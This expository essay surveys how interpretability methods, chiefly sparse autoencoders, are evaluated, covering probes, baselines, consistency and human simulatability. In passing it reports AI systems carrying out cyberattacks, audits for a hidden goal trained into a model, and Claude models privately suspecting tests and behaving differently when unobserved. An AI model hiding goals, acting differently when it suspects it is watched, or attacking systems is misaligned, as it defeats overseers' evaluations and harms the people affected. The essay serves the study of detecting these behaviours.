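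A proxy task can mislead just as a proxy metric can. A lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions would score perfectly on a test of such admissions but still miss strategic deception. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed at the task without achieving the goal.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it now concentrates on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing what models do at different levels of abstraction.

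Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning may reveal less about what they are doing. Claude and other AI systems have also misbehaved, including by carrying out cyberattacks on real systems, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. These are good reasons to want results soon, but they don't show that reconstruction or any other score measures the wrong property. DeepMind's team likewise acknowledges that its approach assumes the goal is to get results within about ten years.

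### Finding concepts nobody specified

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that probing experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on only a few sensible concepts, not how well an SAE decomposes activations. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable concepts, sparse probes on its latents might generalise no better than ordinary probes, so a poor result doesn't necessarily mean the SAE is bad.

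A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still counts against SAEs. Either harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or the SAEs failed to find it, and in both cases a linear probe is the better tool for an important task.

Human labels cause a related problem. Another participant in the discussion imagined a model with its own version of "harmful intent" that correlates at 0.98 with the human version. An SAE that found the model's version would lose points on a test built from human labels, although that version might better predict which requests the model refuses. The participant suggested testing SAEs on how well they predict the model's behaviour instead.

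Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, attribute the mixed record of SAEs to whether the researcher knows the concept beforehand. In probing, steering and unlearning, the researcher names a concept and the method acts on it. SAEs have done poorly at these tasks because many other methods can also use a named concept. In other tasks, the researcher is trying to find the concepts, such as those that predict how many people click on a headline, or those a model represents while it adds two numbers. A linear probe can't find them because it needs labels for a particular concept.

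A concept is "unknown" here if the researcher doesn't know beforehand that it predicts the outcome. The researcher may be familiar with surprise, for example, but not know that it predicts clicks. An SAE trained on headlines found concepts such as protest, economic inequality and direct requests, and one trained on US Congress speeches found criticism of congressional inaction. To generate hypotheses, the researcher checks which latents predict the outcome and reads their descriptions.

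DeepMind's team largely agrees. It calls SAEs a powerful tool for discovery but prefers to build a dataset once it knows what it wants to study. Its example is a set of latents that seemed to show whether a model could recall facts about a person or thing. Steering with them made the model invent answers instead of replying that it didn't know, or give that reply to simple questions. The team and Peng and colleagues therefore disagree mainly about how much research effort discovery justifies, and less about what SAEs can do.

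Discoveries made with a method also need to be compared with baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues note that several earlier successes, including the discovery of misaligned concepts in a model of human preferences, each came from a single example, with comparisons of varying rigor. Marks describes an audit in which researchers had to find a goal that others had deliberately trained into a model. SAEs had looked useful for this, but searching the training data by meaning turned out to be a good alternative.

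Some discoveries may also be due to chance. If none of an SAE's 1,000 latents was related to clicks, about 50 would still pass a statistical test with a 5% false-positive rate. A fair comparison would therefore count only the hypotheses that hold up on new headlines and give each method the same number of attempts.

Marks also describes a case between the two that Peng and colleagues distinguish, in which the researcher knows the concept but has no data that isolates it. In the earlier example of professors and nurses, gender matched profession throughout the training set, so no labels could separate them. A person could still recognise the latents for gender and remove them. Marks attributes most of the value of interpretability to this kind of problem, and only about 35% to finding unanticipated problems. Another participant doubted that such cases would arise often, because the effort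 spent on interpretability could go into collecting the missing data.

| What the researcher has | Example | A simple rival to SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| A concept with labelled examples | detecting harmful requests | linear probe |
| A concept without data that isolates it | removing gender from a classifier of professions | deleting gendered words |
| Only a question | finding a model's hidden goal | searching the training data |

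The competing method in the second row did well when researchers tried it, which made Marks less confident that SAEs would succeed on harder versions of the problem. But deleting words works only if words reveal the concept, and searching the training data requires access to it.

Results from a newer method suggest that discovery can serve as a proper test. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. They rewarded only reconstruction during training, but judged the method by whether it helped with audits. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with these descriptions outperformed the baselines and could succeed without access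 to the model's training data.

### Recovering the true concepts

People who want to understand a network may not accept usefulness as the goal. If the network computes with particular concepts, they want the method that finds those concepts, whether or not anyone has a use for them. Researchers can test directly whether a method does this by using artificial data with known directions. For real networks, where nobody knows the correct concepts, Song and colleagues (2025) favor checking whether separate training runs agree.

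In an early test of consistency, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs trained with different random seeds shared only about 30% of their latents. The other latents may still represent real concepts, because an SAE with room for only some of the real concepts may find different ones each time it is trained.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that true concepts exist and that SAEs of different sizes find overlapping parts of the same set. They start from the assumption that a network builds every activation vector from M directions,

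a = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z_Mv_M

with at most K of the coefficients above zero for any input. They also assume that the coefficients can be worked out from a, and that the inputs include every combination of K concepts in sufficiently varied strengths. Under these conditions, they proved, no other dictionary can describe all the vectors exactly with fewer than K active concepts per input. A dictionary with fewer than M concepts would need at least 2K on some inputs.

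The earlier example of mammals and pigs shows why the strengths have to vary. Absorption saved a latent there only because every pig had the same activations, m + p. If "mammal" and "pig" varied in strength independently, some pigs would have activations such as 3m + p. The dictionary with absorption would need two latents for these, 2m + (m + p), just as the true concepts do, so absorption would no longer save anything on those tokens.

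Real SAEs have too few latents for all the concepts and reconstruct activations only approximately. For this case, Peng and colleagues proved that a dictionary approximately recovers the most common true concepts if its sparsity is right, its reconstruction error is close to the lowest possible, and the data make the concepts distinguishable. Larger dictionaries then add rarer concepts without losing the common ones.

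They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents, about 70% had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their latents, depending on the pair. PCA directions from different collections mostly had no matches, and at most 15% matched for any pair.

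Some broad concepts disappeared as the SAEs grew, then returned as the SAEs grew further. The SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents were best at recovering every level of the hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. In SAEBench, absorption worsened as SAEs grew to 65,000 latents. The two results may be compatible, because the networks differ and Peng and colleagues stress that L0 has to suit the data.

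The theorem's condition on the error is also hard to meet. Most of the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested on known directions recovered few of them. But these SAEs explained only about 71% of the variance, whereas the true directions would have explained all of it. Their error was therefore far from the lowest possible, and the theorem does not apply to them. Even if real concepts exist, ordinary training may fail to find them.

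Agreement between SAEs is also weaker evidence than recovery of known directions. PCA returns the same directions every time on the same data, and SAEs can agree because they share a starting point. Comparing SAEs trained on different texts guards against the first problem, since PCA does badly on that test, but it doesn't show that the shared concepts belong to the network. Randomly initialised transformers can preserve patterns in their input, so two SAEs might agree because both found the same patterns in language.

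In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire proposes as a working hypothesis that the network's own neurons are the units to study, and thinks researchers have been looking for the true units in the wrong place. A neuron's seemingly unrelated jobs are often one job that branched out during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

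In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main job. In 2023, the automated interpretability project that Cammarata started at OpenAI counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, but says the 90% estimate depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely.

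If Cammarata is right, researchers don't need to extract a dictionary, and they could learn little about how the network works from agreement between SAEs. Others doubt that there is one right set of units. One reply to Marks compares SAEs to clustering algorithms, which can organise data usefully without finding the one correct way to divide it. On that view, it makes little sense to choose a method by how close it comes to the truth, and usefulness is again the natural criterion.

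### Faithfulness before readability

Another option is to require faithfulness first and compare methods for readability only afterwards, because a clear description of the latents won't recover what the reconstructed activations leave out. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) argues that SAEs leave out a great deal. Replacing one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction usually reduced a language model's performance to about that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Studying how concepts in several layers interact requires an SAE at each layer, which could reduce performance further.

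Bushnaq adds that reports of loss recovered hide this. An increase in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because lowering an already low loss takes far more training. An SAE could also miss half or even nine tenths of the network's concepts and raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit, if the missing concepts are rare or matter little on most tokens.

If faithfulness were the only criterion, though, the best choice would be to keep the original activation vector, which preserves every prediction perfectly but which people can't read. Replying to Bushnaq, Leo Gao agreed about the compute comparison and proposed also measuring whether someone can write an explanation that is both necessary and sufficient for a latent to be active. The best methods would then be those that no other method beats on both measures at once.

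Such a pair of measures still leaves many candidates. Setting a minimum level of faithfulness narrows them down, but the result can depend heavily on the minimum chosen. Of the SAEs compared earlier, BatchTopK explains 72% of the variance and Matryoshka explains 70%. If the minimum is 70%, both qualify, and the Matryoshka SAE is then preferred for its better absorption score. If the minimum is 71%, only BatchTopK qualifies. Justifying either minimum requires knowing how a loss of 1 percentage point in explained variance affects the intended use.

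Marks doubts that the minimum should be high, arguing that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should already be useful. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits this view, since the researchers could change the model's behaviour in an informative way even though they understood it very incompletely. But someone who wants assurance that a model contains no hidden goal can't ignore the part that isn't understood, because the goal might be there.

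### Human understanding

An explanation scores well on simulatability only if someone can use it to predict what the network does, which none of the reconstruction scores measure. That seems the right test for an explanation meant for people, especially as the human studies found that people's confidence and satisfaction are poor indicators of how much they have understood.

But an explanation can be convincing and wrong. Asking for predictions instead of opinions gives some protection, because a false explanation should lead to wrong predictions. However, the follow-up to *ConSim* found that simulators can do well by judging the texts themselves or by using concepts to decode hidden class names. A false explanation can also correctly predict the network's output on ordinary inputs. If a hospital always X-rayed its pneumonia patients on one particular machine, "the network looks for signs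 of pneumonia" and "the network recognises the machine" would predict the same diagnoses. Only inputs for which the two predictions differ, such as a healthy patient's X-ray from that machine, can show which explanation is true.

The text descriptions by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the same worry, because fluent sentences about a model's thoughts are easy to believe. Training doesn't explicitly reward the descriptions for being faithful or readable. The researchers therefore used other methods to check what the descriptions suggested about Claude Opus 4.6, including that it sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being tested. Steering the model or changing its prompt can test such a claim in a way that asking more readers can't.

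### Several scores and the choice of baseline

Karvonen and colleagues leave it to SAEBench's users to pick the scores that matter for their purpose. This respects the real differences between purposes, but it also gives the inventor of a new SAE eight chances to look good. If the new SAE were no better or worse than the old one, and the eight scores varied independently, the new SAE would come first on at least one of them with a probability of

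1 − (1/2)⁸ ≈ 0.996

Requiring a statistically significant lead, with a 5% risk of a false lead on each score, lowers the probability of at least one false lead across eight independent scores to 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 0.34. The real scores are not independent, so the numbers will differ, but a lead on one score chosen after seeing the results is still weak evidence.

Researchers have similar freedom in choosing a baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues wanted SAEs to succeed, and promising results repeatedly misled them at first, as they describe in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. Each time they looked hard for a strong baseline, the SAEs' advantage disappeared. A researcher who stops looking for baselines after the first good result will therefore tend to overestimate a new method, even without meaning to.

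Researchers can remove much of this freedom by writing down the criterion and the baseline before seeing any results. For unlearning hazardous biology, for example, they could commit to comparing methods by their accuracy on new biology questions, including only methods that keep at least 99% of the original accuracy elsewhere. The baseline would be a linear probe that triggers a refusal. Researchers should also set the smallest difference that counts, using measurements like those in Chanin's audit, and commit to publishing the other scores regardless of the results, so that readers with a different purpose can use the full profile.

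Exploratory research needs more freedom than this. DeepMind's team suggests that researchers follow their curiosity for about two weeks before looking for a task that could confirm their findings. The team says Lindsey finds such tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. Researchers on one project under Lindsey spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is before they found a direction to test.

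Even a late test needs the right criterion, as the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows. Several steering directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested, but didn't make it behave worse. The researchers wanted to measure how often the model misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test, so they needed to choose directions by how well each one suppressed that suspicion, and only then look at the behaviour. Choosing the direction that produced the most misbehaviour would have inflated the rate they were trying to measure.
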